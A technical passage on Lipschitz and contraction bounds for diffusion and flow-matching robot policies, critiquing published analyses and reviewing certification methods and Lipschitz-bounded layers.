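The ordinary constant $\ell_x$ measures how much the velocity changes, but not in which direction. The fields $v = 5x$ and $v = -5x$ both have $\ell_x = 5$. Over one unit of sampling time, the first multiplies the distance between two trajectories by about 148, and the second divides it by the same factor.

A one-sided Lipschitz constant $\mu$ keeps the sign. It is a number such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

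$$\big\langle v(x,t,o) - v(y,t,o),\; x - y \big\rangle \;\le\; \mu\,\|x - y\|^2.$$

The inner product on the left picks out the part of the velocity difference that lies along the line between the two points, which is the only part that changes their distance. For a smooth field with Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $v$ with respect to $x$, the smallest valid $\mu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$ over all points. This $\mu$ never exceeds $\ell_x$ and can be negative.

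Grönwall's argument works unchanged with $\mu$ in place of $\ell_x$:

$$\|a - a'\| \;\le\; \ell_o\,\delta\;\frac{e^{\mu} - 1}{\mu}, \qquad L_z \le e^{\mu}.$$

With $\mu = -5$ and the other numbers as before, the bound on the action change is 0.004 instead of 0.59. The sampling process is then a contraction that shrinks differences in the starting noise to less than 1% of their size. This does not imply that the robot's own motion converges.

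Euler steps can destroy the contraction if they are too long. One step multiplies the distance between two trajectories with the same observation by at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\mu}{K} + \frac{\ell_x^2}{K^2}}.$$

For $\mu = -5$, $\ell_x = 5$ and ten steps, this factor is 0.5 and the bound on the action change is again 0.004. If $\ell_x$ is 20, each of the ten steps can double the distance, even though the continuous flow contracts. This happens when the field spirals quickly inwards, because each long straight step overshoots the curve. With these constants, guaranteeing contraction takes more than 40 steps. A certificate for the actual sampler therefore needs both the one-sided constant, for the direction, and the ordinary Lipschitz constant, for the step length.

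### When the velocity field steepens near the end

The ordinary constant can fail completely on a policy that works perfectly. Suppose there is exactly one demonstrated action for each observation, $a = Go$, where the gain $G$ is a positive number. A perfectly trained flow policy then has the velocity

$$v(x,t,o) = \frac{Go - x}{1 - t},$$

which is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. Its trajectories are straight lines, $x(t) = (1-t)z + tGo$, and all of them end at $Go$. So $L_o$ is exactly $G$ and $L_z$ is exactly zero.

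The velocity's ordinary constant at time $t$ is $\ell_x(t) = 1/(1-t)$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. When the constants vary with time, Grönwall's inequality becomes

$$\|a - a'\| \;\le\; \delta \int_0^1 \ell_o(t)\, \exp\!\left(\int_t^1 \ell_x(s)\,ds\right) dt,$$

and for this policy the right-hand side is infinite. At $t = 0.99$, the corresponding bound for two noise vectors allows their distance to have grown a hundredfold, when it has actually shrunk to a hundredth. The one-sided constant is $-1/(1-t)$. Putting it in place of $\ell_x$ and integrating up to a time just short of 1 gives a bound that tends to $G\delta$, the exact answer.

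An Euler sampler never evaluates the network at $t = 1$, so its ordinary bound stays finite. With $K$ steps, the bounds for this field are $L_z \le K + 1$ and $L_o \le KG$. At 64 steps, the bound on $L_o$ is 64 times the true value, and adding steps loosens it further without changing the policy's output.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense-Jump Flow Matching with Non-Uniform Time Scheduling for Robotic Policies* that flow policies can get worse when they take more sampling steps, even though finer steps should follow the learned velocities more accurately. One of their two explanations is this same growth in the Lipschitz constant, which makes the velocity field non-Lipschitz near $t = 1$ so that it amplifies small errors.

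The paper's derivation doesn't establish that. It uses the field $-x/(1-t)$, which is the case above with zero as the only demonstrated action, and in that case errors shrink as $t$ approaches 1. The derivation relies on the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees a unique solution when the field is Lipschitz, but a field can fail that condition and still be stable.

Trajectories can become unstable late in sampling when similar observations have several demonstrated actions. If the demonstrations are −1 and +1 in equal numbers, the ideal velocity pushes trajectories near the midpoint apart once $t$ exceeds about 0.38, and does so increasingly strongly as $t$ grows. Trajectories near either action still converge. The ordinary Lipschitz constant is large in both regions, so it doesn't distinguish separation from convergence.

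Chen and colleagues' remedy changes both training and sampling. During training, they draw $t$ from a U-shaped distribution that favours times near 0 and near 1. At run time, the sampler takes all but one of its steps between $t = 0$ and $t = 0.5$, then goes from 0.5 to 1 in the last step. They tested the two changes separately on three simulated tasks with five training seeds. The table gives success rates on Walker2D, in which a two-legged robot has to keep walking.

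| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | 68.8% | 84.6% | 77.6% | 71.2% | 66.6% |
| U-shaped training only | 82.2% | 88.2% | 76.8% | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| Jump only | 68.8% | 84.6% | 82.2% | 87.4% | 85.0% |
| Both | 82.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 89.8% | 86.8% |

The jump makes no difference with one or two steps, because the two samplers are then the same. The effect was much smaller on the other tasks. Going from its best step count to 64 steps lowered ordinary flow matching from about 87% to 85% at turning a pen in a robot hand, and from 91.2% to 88.4% at making a humanoid stand up. With both changes, the 64-step figures were 86.4% and 90.4%.

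Chen and colleagues' other explanation is memorisation. In the middle and later part of the flow, the learned velocity on held-out expert data pointed more towards the nearest training action than towards the expert's actual action. This explanation seems at least as plausible, since the Walker2D policy was trained on only eight episodes. The jump would also help against memorisation. With an ideal network, a jump from time $t$ to 1 lands on the average of all demonstrated actions that could have produced the current mixture. This average covers more demonstrations from $t = 0.5$ than from $t = 63/64$, where an ordinary 64-step sampler takes its last step. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, because the jump avoids both the steep region and the memorised one, and Chen and colleagues measured task performance, not how much the action moves.

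The jump makes a Lipschitz bound much tighter. For the field with a single demonstrated action, the ordinary bound with 64 steps drops from $64G$ to at most $3G$ for $L_o$, and from 65 to at most 4 for $L_z$. The true values are still $G$ for $L_o$ and zero for $L_z$. An engineer who has only ordinary constants would have a reason to use such a sampler even if it didn't improve task performance.

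### The step factor of a diffusion sampler

Diffusion policies have the same difficulty at every step. A diffusion model mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ according to

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;a + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_k}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from 1 at $k = 0$, the clean action, to nearly 0 at the last $k$, almost pure noise. The network learns to estimate the noise, and $\hat\varepsilon_k(x, o)$ denotes its estimate. The DDIM sampler (denoising diffusion implicit models) adds no fresh noise. At each step it uses the estimate to work out a clean action, then mixes that action and the estimated noise again at the next lower noise level. Collecting the terms gives

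$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\,x_k + c_k\,\hat\varepsilon_k(x_k, o), \qquad c_k = \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{k-1}} - \frac{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_k}}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}},$$

with $\alpha_k = \bar\alpha_k / \bar\alpha_{k-1}$. For two runs with the same noise, the triangle inequality then gives

$$\Delta_{k-1} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}} + |c_k|\,\ell_x\right)\Delta_k \;+\; |c_k|\,\ell_o\,\delta.$$

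The bracket is the step factor. Since $\bar\alpha_k$ is smaller than $\bar\alpha_{k-1}$, $\alpha_k$ is below 1 and $1/\sqrt{\alpha_k}$ is above 1. The step factor therefore exceeds 1 even if the network's Lipschitz constant is zero. Over all the steps, the $1/\sqrt{\alpha_k}$ terms alone multiply to $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, with $\bar\alpha$ taken at the noisiest level. This product is 100 if that $\bar\alpha$ is 0.0001. A proof that uses only $\ell_x$ and the triangle inequality therefore cannot show that a DDIM sampler contracts.

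Many such samplers contract anyway, because $c_k$ is negative. When the partly formed action moves up, a good network's noise estimate also rises, and the sampler subtracts a multiple of that estimate. Consider a step from $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$ to $\bar\alpha_{k-1} = 0.6$, where $1/\sqrt{\alpha_k}$ is 1.095 and $c_k$ is −0.142. If there is only one demonstrated action, the ideal noise estimate rises by 1.414 for each unit that $x_k$ rises. The two effects oppose each other, so the step multiplies a change in $x_k$ by $1.095 - 0.142 \times 1.414 \approx 0.89$. The triangle inequality adds the sizes of the two effects and gives a factor of 1.30.

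A proof of contraction needs a lower bound on this response. Suppose the change in the noise estimate, measured along the change in $x$, is at least $m$ times as large as the change in $x$:

$$\big\langle \hat\varepsilon_k(x,o) - \hat\varepsilon_k(y,o),\; x - y\big\rangle \;\ge\; m\,\|x-y\|^2.$$

The square of the step factor is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_k} - \frac{2|c_k|\,m}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}} + c_k^2\,\ell_x^2.$$

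With $m = \ell_x = 1.414$ this gives 0.80, and its square root, 0.89, is the true factor. If the response in some direction falls below about 0.67, the step expands distances in that direction. The argument also applies to DDPM, the older sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, if the two runs share all their noise. This is because DDPM has the same first term, $1/\sqrt{\alpha_k}$, although its coefficient on the network's output is different.

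A recent claim of contraction runs into this problem. In *STEP*, Li, Cong and colleagues (2026) shorten sampling by starting from a predicted action instead of pure noise, and they argue that the remaining diffusion steps shrink any error in the prediction. They assume an ordinary Lipschitz constant for the network and assert, with only a sketch of a proof, that well-designed noise schedules make each step's factor less than 1. A network with constant output is a counterexample, because its Lipschitz constant is zero but each step still multiplies the error by $1/\sqrt{\alpha_k}$, which is greater than 1.

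The method may still work well. With two sampling steps on a real arm, it picked and placed a cube in 95% of 20 trials and stacked cubes in 80%, compared with 60% on each task for DDIM.

### Training a sampler to contract

Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, try to produce contraction by changing the training objective. They write the sampler in continuous time as

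$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t)\,x + h(t)\,\hat\varepsilon(x, o, t),$$

where the noise schedule fixes $f$ and $h$. Only the network's Jacobian with respect to the partly formed action, $J_\varepsilon$, can change during training. Their theorem says that the process contracts if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $J_\varepsilon$ stays below $-f/h$. They add a penalty on that matrix to the usual denoising loss. Computing all its eigenvalues would be slow, so they offer two substitutes, an estimate of the largest eigenvalue from three or four rounds of power iteration and a matrix norm. Their experiments use the norm, which pulls every eigenvalue towards −0.1. They choose the weight of the penalty for each task from values between 0.001 and 100.

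The condition as written has the wrong sign for sampling. In their notation, $t$ runs from 0 at the clean action to 1 at pure noise, and the sampler goes from 1 back to 0. A process that contracts in one direction of time expands in the other, so for the sampler to contract, the smallest eigenvalue has to stay above $-f/h$. The case of a single demonstrated action confirms this. With their kind of noise schedule, $-f/h$ equals the noise level $\sigma_t$, and the ideal network's response is $1/\sigma_t$. At a noise level of 0.5, the response is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, so their condition fails even though every sampling trajectory is converging on the action.

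If the code follows the formulas, the penalty pushes the sampler towards expansion and the denoising loss counteracts it. But Abyaneh and colleagues report that samples from a penalised toy model gather near the centres of the modes, as they would under contraction, so the code may use another convention. The performance gains could also come from general smoothing of the network.

Even with the right sign, the penalty would only encourage contraction. It acts on samples drawn during training and competes with the denoising loss, so the condition isn't guaranteed to hold for other actions, observations or noise levels. According to Abyaneh and colleagues, the contraction penalty typically drops sharply early in training, then rises and levels off, because extreme contraction is incompatible with accurate denoising. They prove a result for any network that meets their condition, but don't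 verify that a trained network meets it. They also allow the penalty to be applied only to the later, less noisy steps, which leaves the early steps free to separate different modes.

The measured gains are uneven and modest on average. On 14 offline reinforcement learning datasets, the average score was 65.7, compared with 61.2 for the method they built on. Across eight imitation tests in simulation, the average success rate with a transformer network was 78%, compared with 64% for the method they extended. With a U-Net, a convolutional network, the average was 90%, compared with 88% for an ordinary diffusion policy, and performance fell on one of the eight tests. The advantage was larger when they trained on a tenth of the data. Training took 14% to 20% longer than for the two methods they extended. They picked the penalty weight that performed best on each task, which probably makes the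 gains look somewhat larger. On a physical arm, with 20 trials per task, the policy often did better than its counterpart without the penalty, particularly on the two tasks that needed the most precision.

None of this measures $L_o$. The penalty applies to the network's response to the partly formed action while the robot's state stays fixed, and Abyaneh and colleagues leave sensitivity to the state for future work. A proof of contraction would directly bound $L_z$. It would also help limit $L_o$ by stopping earlier differences from compounding, but the observation enters again at every step, and the bound on $L_o$ would still be proportional to $\ell_o$.

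Stronger contraction can even raise $L_o$. Take the field $v = r(Go - x)$, which pulls the action towards $Go$ at a constant rate $r$. Its output is exactly

$$a = e^{-r} z + (1 - e^{-r})\,G o.$$

As $r$ goes from 1 to 5, $L_z$ drops from 0.37 to 0.007 while $L_o$ rises from $0.63G$ to $0.99G$. The action depends less on the noise because it depends more on the observation. If the camera shifted, the actions would then be displaced by a similar amount for every noise sample.

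Contraction matters more for $L_o$ when the sampler's starting point depends on the observation, as in the method of Li and colleagues. A camera shift then moves the predicted starting action, and the sampling steps multiply that movement by up to $L_z$. If the predictor has Lipschitz constant $\ell_p$ in the observation, this adds $L_z\,\ell_p$ to the bound on $L_o$. With the ten-step bound of 57.7 for $L_z$, this term could easily dominate, but with a proven $\mu$ of −5 in continuous time it would be less than 1% of $\ell_p$.

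### One-step policies

The bound does not compound when a policy samples in a single step. A one-step flow policy outputs $a = z + v(z, 0, o)$, so $L_o \le \ell_o$ and $L_z \le 1 + \ell_x$. In the running example, the bound on the action change is 0.02 with one step, compared with 0.23 with ten. For the policy with a single demonstrated action, the one-step bound on $L_o$ is exact and equals $G$.

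An ordinary flow-matching network is poorly suited to sampling in a single step when there are several ways to act. At $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about which demonstration to follow, so the ideal network moves every sample to the average of the demonstrated actions. In the example of the robot and the post, that average causes a collision. Ordinary flow matching also did clearly worse on Walker2D with one step than with two.

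Distillation avoids the averaging by training a second network to reproduce a multi-step policy's output in one or a few evaluations. Li and colleagues tested one distilled policy, Consistency Policy, on tasks with camera images. It took 24 to 36 milliseconds per query, compared with more than 700 for a diffusion policy with 100 steps. It succeeded 99% of the time at lifting an object, compared with 100% for the slower policy, but only 20% of the time at hanging up a tool, compared with 86%. They describe another distilled policy, OneDP, as close to the 100-step original while using a single step.

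A one-step network that reproduces its teacher exactly has the same $L_o$. If the teacher's action jumps when the camera shifts, the student's action does too, and the student's $\ell_o$ must be large enough to allow that jump. Distillation makes the bound easier to derive because it replaces the sampling loop with one pass through one network. The remaining looseness comes from bounding that network.

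## Computing a bound for a trained network, and how loose it is

Every bound on a policy's action needs values for $\ell_x$ and $\ell_o$, the Lipschitz constants of the network inside the sampler. Training doesn't provide them, and computing them exactly is impractical for all but tiny networks. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so a network with $n$ such units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, each with its own linear function. Brau and colleagues note that even deciding exactly whether a ReLU classifier is robust around one input is NP-complete.

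Engineers therefore compute an upper bound, and repeated sampling steps magnify any excess in it. If the best available bound on $\ell_x$ in the ten-step example is 10 instead of 5, the bound on $L_z$ rises from 57.7 to 1,024.

### Multiplying the layer norms

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and then applies an activation such as ReLU. The most by which $W$ can lengthen a vector is its spectral norm, $\|W\|$, and ReLU never enlarges a change. For a network of $m$ such layers, this gives

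$$L \;\le\; \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\| \cdots \|W_m\|.$$

The calculation takes little compute for a network of any size. Power iteration, one of the estimation methods that Luo reviews, finds a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W$ and its transpose. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a rigorous certificate must add a small margin for error. Li and colleagues computed layer norms for diffusion policies, which in their experiments have about 256 million parameters.

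The product is valid but assumes that each layer's output changes in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. A network with one input, two ReLU units and one output shows what can go wrong:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The output is always 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. The input layer copies $x$ to both units, turning a change of 1 into a vector of length $\sqrt2$, so its norm is $\sqrt2$. The output layer subtracts one unit from the other and also has norm $\sqrt2$. The product of the two norms is 2, which is larger than the true constant because the input layer always changes both units equally and the output layer cancels equal changes.

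Such mismatches compound with depth. If each of 20 layers stretches the actual change by only 70% of that layer's maximum factor, the product of the maximum factors is about 1,250 times too large.

A skip connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output $g(x)$, so the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most $1 + L_g$, where $L_g$ is the constant of $g$. Ten such blocks with $L_g = 1$ therefore give a bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, although the product of the $L_g$ values alone is 1.

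### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, a method from 2019, gets a tighter bound by analysing all the layers together. If the input to a ReLU changes by $u$ and its output changes by $p$, then $p$ lies between 0 and $u$, so $p(u - p) \ge 0$. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable $L$.

In the two-unit network, both units receive the same change $u$. If their outputs change by $p_1$ and $p_2$, the network's output changes by $p_1 - p_2$. A weight of 2 on each inequality gives

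$$u^2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2 \;=\; 2p_1(u - p_1) + 2p_2(u - p_2) + (u - p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This gives a bound of 1, half the norm product. No other choice of weights gives a tighter bound, because each inequality constrains only one unit. Together, the inequalities allow one unit to change as much as the input while the other stays constant, which is impossible for two identical units.

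For larger networks, the search for weights is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a certain matrix, here with at least one row per neuron, to have no negative eigenvalues. With $n$ neurons, a standard dense solver needs on the order of $n^4$ operations per iteration. For 100,000 neurons, storing the matrix in double precision takes 80 gigabytes. Published tests of LipSDP and its successors have mostly used classifiers with at most a few thousand neurons, far fewer than the action network of a modern policy has.

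One variant needs less computation because it uses a single weight per layer instead of one per neuron, but this loosens the bound. Other variants rely on each layer interacting directly only with its neighbours. ECLipsE (2024) replaces the large matrix condition with a sequence of smaller ones, one per layer, and gives a somewhat looser bound. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to depth but still rises steeply with width. Width is a problem for policies that use cameras, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

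In principle, an engineer could treat the whole sampler as one very deep network and bound it with a single semidefinite program. This could account for the cancellation between the partly formed action and the network's correction, which a step-by-step bound with ordinary Lipschitz constants ignores. But ten sampling steps would involve ten times as many neurons as one step, and a dense solver would have to do about 10,000 times as much work per iteration.

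### Bounding the Jacobian in a region

A local bound can be much tighter. On a convex region, such as a box or a ball, the Lipschitz constant is at most the largest norm that the network's Jacobian $J$ reaches there. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

$$J(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one.

If $x$ stays between 1 and 2 in the two-unit network, both units are always active, so $J = 1 - 1 = 0$ and the bound is exact. If $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, both units switch on or off at zero. A method such as LipSDP, which uses only the fact that each slope lies between 0 and 1, then gives a bound of 1.

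For a deeper network, the method propagates the region through the layers to find which units might switch. In a small region, few units might switch, and the bound can be close to exact. As the region grows, more units might switch and the bound gets looser. The method takes more computation than a normal run of the network but far less than solving a semidefinite program.

Splitting a region into smaller pieces and taking the largest of their bounds gives a tighter result. A camera can shift along three axes and rotate about three, so dividing each range into ten gives a million pieces. That may be feasible for a small network, but the analysis also needs a model of how camera movement changes the image. Splitting the range of every pixel is impossible, since cutting 150,528 ranges in half would give $2^{150{,}528}$ pieces. For a sampler, the region must also cover the partly formed actions,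 and propagating it through the layers loosens the bound further.

### Attention and other multiplications

The layer-product method fails completely for standard dot-product attention. An attention layer scores a query against a set of keys, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average a set of values. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same list of tokens.

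Take three tokens with one number each, $q$, $s$ and $-s$, and use the tokens themselves as queries, keys and values. The output for the token $q$ is

$$y(q) = \frac{q\,e^{q^2} + s\,e^{qs} - s\,e^{-qs}}{e^{q^2} + e^{qs} + e^{-qs}}.$$

At $q = 0$ the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The output's slope there is $(1 + 2s^2)/3$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. No finite Lipschitz constant holds for every $s$. When the tokens are further apart, a small change in $q$ shifts the weights more, and each shift moves the average further.

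Some convolutional policies have the same problem because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Chi-UNet, one of the networks Pan and colleagues test in *Much Ado About Noising*, uses FiLM conditioning, which multiplies internal features by a scale computed from the observation. In the simplest case the layer outputs $o \cdot x$, and its slope in $x$ is $o$. Bounding $\ell_x$ therefore requires a limit on the observation's magnitude, which a product of weight norms does not include.

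Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on tokens of limited size. Pixel values and joint readings have physical limits, and the analysis can restrict the noise to a ball, as before. Many transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a roughly fixed size before attention.

However, normalisation can be very steep. It divides by $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $v$ is the variance of the token's entries and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-5}$. When the entries are nearly equal, this multiplies a change by as much as 316. The transformers in *Much Ado About Noising* have eight layers, and eight factors of 316 multiply to $10^{20}$. If a local analysis could prove that the variance never falls below 0.1, the product would drop to about $10^4$. A useful bound for a transformer policy therefore depends on showing that the internal tokens stay away from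 the regions where normalisation is steep.

### Measuring sensitivity from below

Sampling and attacks give only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, as the camera measurements did. An attack searches for an input change with an unusually large effect instead of choosing one at random. The norm of the gradient at one point is also a lower bound, because it is the limit of the ratios of output change to input change for nearby inputs.

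Random sampling easily misses rare steep regions. If such a region contains 0.1% of the inputs, 1,000 independent samples all miss it with probability 37%. Luo also reviews estimates based on extreme value theory, which extrapolate from sampled maxima to the largest value that more sampling might find. These estimates can fall below the true constant, so they aren't certificates either.

The looseness ratio is the certified bound divided by the largest sensitivity that measurement or attack has found. Both must be for the same input, region and norms. A large ratio doesn't by itself show that the bound is bad, because the measurement or attack may have found much less than the true maximum. Suppose the bound is 100, the true constant is 50 and the best attack reaches 5. The ratio is 20, but the bound is only twice the true constant, and the other factor of 10 comes from the weak attack.

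### Layer norms and sampled gradients in diffusion policies

Li and colleagues report both kinds of figure for twelve diffusion policies, two for each of six simulated tasks, one taking numerical state inputs and the other images. They divide each network into four parts, take the largest spectral norm in each part and multiply the four values. They also compute the gradient of the network's noise estimate at 10,000 validation samples for Push-T and 1,000 for every other task, and record the largest norm. Their table includes the ratio of the two figures.

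| Task | Norm figure, state | Largest gradient, state | Quotient | Norm figure, images | Largest gradient, images | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 955 | 54.9 | 17 | 1.1 million | 132.4 | 8,500 |
| Lift | 427 | 236.5 | 1.8 | 8.1 million | 256.0 | 32,000 |
| Can | 1,780 | 250.0 | 7.1 | 33 million | 229.0 | 145,000 |
| Square | 69,000 | 267.8 | 260 | 43 million | 187.4 | 230,000 |
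| ToolHang | 200,000 | 236.4 | 840 | 120 million | 361.9 | 330,000 |
| Transport | 1.3 million | 340.4 | 4,000 | 68 million | 404.9 | 170,000 |

Li and colleagues report norm figures from $10^{2.63}$ for Lift and $10^{2.98}$ for Push-T, both with state inputs, to $10^{8.08}$ for ToolHang with image inputs. (The logarithm printed beside Lift's gradient of 236.5 corresponds to 186, which would make Lift's quotient 2.3.) The norm figures vary by a factor of about 280,000, while the largest sampled gradients vary by a factor of about 7. On the Can task, switching from states to images raises the norm figure about 19,000-fold, but the largest sampled gradient falls slightly. The norm figure is therefore a poor guide to which of these policies is more sensitive.

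The quotients aren't true looseness ratios, because the norm figures aren't valid upper bounds. A valid bound has to multiply the norms of all the layers, and each network has many more than the four included here. The smallest layer norm that Li and colleagues report is 1.05 for Push-T from states and 1.64 for ToolHang from images, so including any omitted layer would raise the product in both cases. For ToolHang, including ten more layers would raise it by a factor of at least 140.

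Their theorem does multiply all the layers, but it too omits parts of the bound. They correctly add 1 to the constant for an additive skip connection, but then drop it. If every weight in the main path were zero, their product would be zero, even though the skip connection would still pass its input through with a constant of 1. They also prove that a convolution's bound needs a factor that depends on its kernel size ($\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ per layer for a kernel that spans five time steps), but leave that factor out of the product. A corrected product would probably be much larger than the published figures, so the quotients of 17 and 330,000 probably understate how loose norm products are for these networks.

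Both sets of figures concern $\ell_x$, the response to the partly formed action. In the table, "images" describes what the policy observes, not the input Li and colleagues varied. A bound for a shifted camera would also need $\ell_o$, which includes the image encoder.

A large $\ell_x$ can be correct. With a single demonstrated action, the ideal gradient at noise level $\sigma$ is $1/\sigma$, so a gradient of 54.9 is correct at a noise level of 0.018, and 361.9 is correct at 0.0028. Sampling ends at low noise levels, so the largest gradients may come from the last steps.

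Even an exact value of $\ell_x$ would not be enough for a useful bound. In a DDIM step from $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$ to $\bar\alpha_{k-1} = 0.6$, a constant of 54.9 would allow the distance between two runs to grow by a factor of 8.9. Li and colleagues measured the ratio of the distance to a reference run after a step to the distance before it, and found values between 0.63 and 0.90. Errors therefore shrank in their tests, but this cannot be proved from an ordinary Lipschitz constant.

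They say these ratios confirm their proof that the sampler contracts, but the proof requires a condition that no network or noise schedule can meet, because $1/\sqrt{\alpha_k}$ alone exceeds 1. The measured ratios are evidence about typical errors and don't bound the worst case.

### How sensitive flow and regression policies are

Pan and colleagues come closer to measuring $L_o$. They compare flow policies with regression policies, which predict a single action and use no noise. For each task, they choose 100 states where the demonstrated actions are most ambiguous. In each state, they perturb the expert's action in 64 random ways, execute each perturbed action in simulation and query the policy on the resulting observations. This avoids testing the policy on observations that could never occur.

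The paper's main text calls the result the policy's sensitivity to its input, but the appendix formula divides the change in action by the size of the nudge rather than by the change in observation. The figure therefore combines the policy's response with the simulator's. If a nudge of 1 changes the observation by 0.1 and the policy's next action by 0.3, the formula gives 0.3, although the policy's sensitivity to the observation is 3. As printed, the formula also compares the policy's new action with the expert's earlier one. Unless this is a notation error, normal progress through the task also adds to the figure.

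Each published figure is the largest ratio from each state, averaged over states. On Push-T with numerical inputs and the Chi-UNet network, it is 0.31 ± 0.01 for the flow policy and 0.85 ± 0.58 for regression. On the kitchen task with the same network, it is 13.31 ± 4.13 for the flow policy and 13.47 ± 2.80 for regression. The flow policy has the lower average in all nine combinations of three tasks and three networks, but the ranges overlap in all but one. The exception is Push-T with the Sudeep-DiT transformer, where the flow policy averages 0.22 ± 0.02 and regression averages 0.52 ± 0.11. The results don't suggest that flow policies are more sensitive than regression policies, and they are only weak evidence that flow policies are less sensitive.

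Pan and colleagues also prove a bound on $L_o$ that avoids exponential growth over the sampling steps. It applies to a perfectly trained flow, followed exactly, whose actions have a log-concave distribution for each observation. Such a distribution has a single peak. Its concentration $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the negative log density, which equals one divided by the variance for a one-dimensional Gaussian. Then

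$$L_o \;\le\; \ell_o\,\sqrt{1 + 1/\kappa}.$$

For example, a flow that produces a Gaussian action with mean $Go$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 has $L_o = G$. Its velocity field has an $\ell_o$ of about $5.5G$, so the theorem overestimates $L_o$ by a factor of five to six. That excess is modest, but the theorem doesn't certify a trained policy, because a trained network only approximates the ideal velocity field. The theorem also doesn't cover policies with several separate modes.

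Single-peaked action distributions may be common in practice. Pan and colleagues sampled many actions in states where several choices seemed reasonable, such as when a robot could push a block from either side, and found no separate clusters. They also replaced each sampled action with the average over 64 noise draws. This average could be a bad action if the policy were choosing between distinct modes, but success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on the kitchen task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

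They also collected new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that each observation had only one correct action. The flow policy still succeeded more often than regression, 72% against 64%, but the gap narrowed from 20 percentage points to 8. They conclude that multimodality doesn't explain most of the advantage of generative policies on these benchmarks, though they allow that some hidden multimodality may remain. They leave policies trained on many tasks to future work.

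Their explanation is that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations, so the training data rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly the same input. The network can then learn one action for each observation and switch quickly between actions as the observation changes. The action distribution has one peak at every observation, but the policy has a large $L_o$ wherever it switches. No method can certify a small Lipschitz bound for such a policy.

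### Attacks on the camera image

Tiny adversarial changes to camera images can make π0.5 fail. In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, one step on the usual 8-bit scale, and the success rate fell by 38 percentage points. With changes of up to 3/255, the policy failed almost every time. The evidence covers one model and a few simulated tasks.

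Another attack with the same limit on image changes and the same amount of computation reduced success by only 17 points at 1/255 and moved the action less than half as far. An engineer who tried only that attack would underestimate the policy's sensitivity by more than a factor of two.

A change of 1/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 1.5. A policy would need an $L_o$ of at most 0.066 in those units to guarantee that no such change moves the action by more than 0.1. A loose camera mount can produce only a small fraction of the possible image changes, because the camera has six degrees of freedom. A bound that covers only the changes caused by camera movement could therefore be much smaller than one that covers every change to the pixels.

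## Policies built or trained to be less sensitive

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's norm product small. Some architectures limit the sensitivity of every layer, so the whole network has a known Lipschitz constant whatever weights it learns. Other methods use an ordinary network and add a penalty on sensitivity to the training objective. The penalty usually makes the policy less sensitive, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on its sensitivity at any input.

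### Layers with a fixed constant

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four kinds of limited layer. The simplest uses spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value:

$$W = \frac{A}{\|A\|}.$$

Training adjusts $A$, but the network uses $W$, whose norm is always 1. A stack of such layers with ReLU activations has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying its output by $\gamma$ changes this bound to $\gamma$.

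Limiting each layer's norm separately can make the whole network much less sensitive than the limit allows. Suppose one layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second to a quarter, and the next layer does the opposite. Both layers have norm 1, so the certified constant, which is the product of the norms, is also 1. But together the layers shrink every change to a quarter of its size, so the true constant is 0.25.

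Orthogonal layers prevent this by preserving the length of every change. The Cayley transform produces them from any square matrix $\theta$:

$$S = \theta - \theta^\top, \qquad W = (I - S)(I + S)^{-1}.$$

In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of $S$ are −0.5 and 0.5, then $W$ has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53°. Composing rotations gives another rotation, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 for the combined linear layers stays exact however many there are. The almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer is an alternative that needs less computation. It rescales each column of $A$ just enough to guarantee that the resulting matrix has a norm of at most 1.

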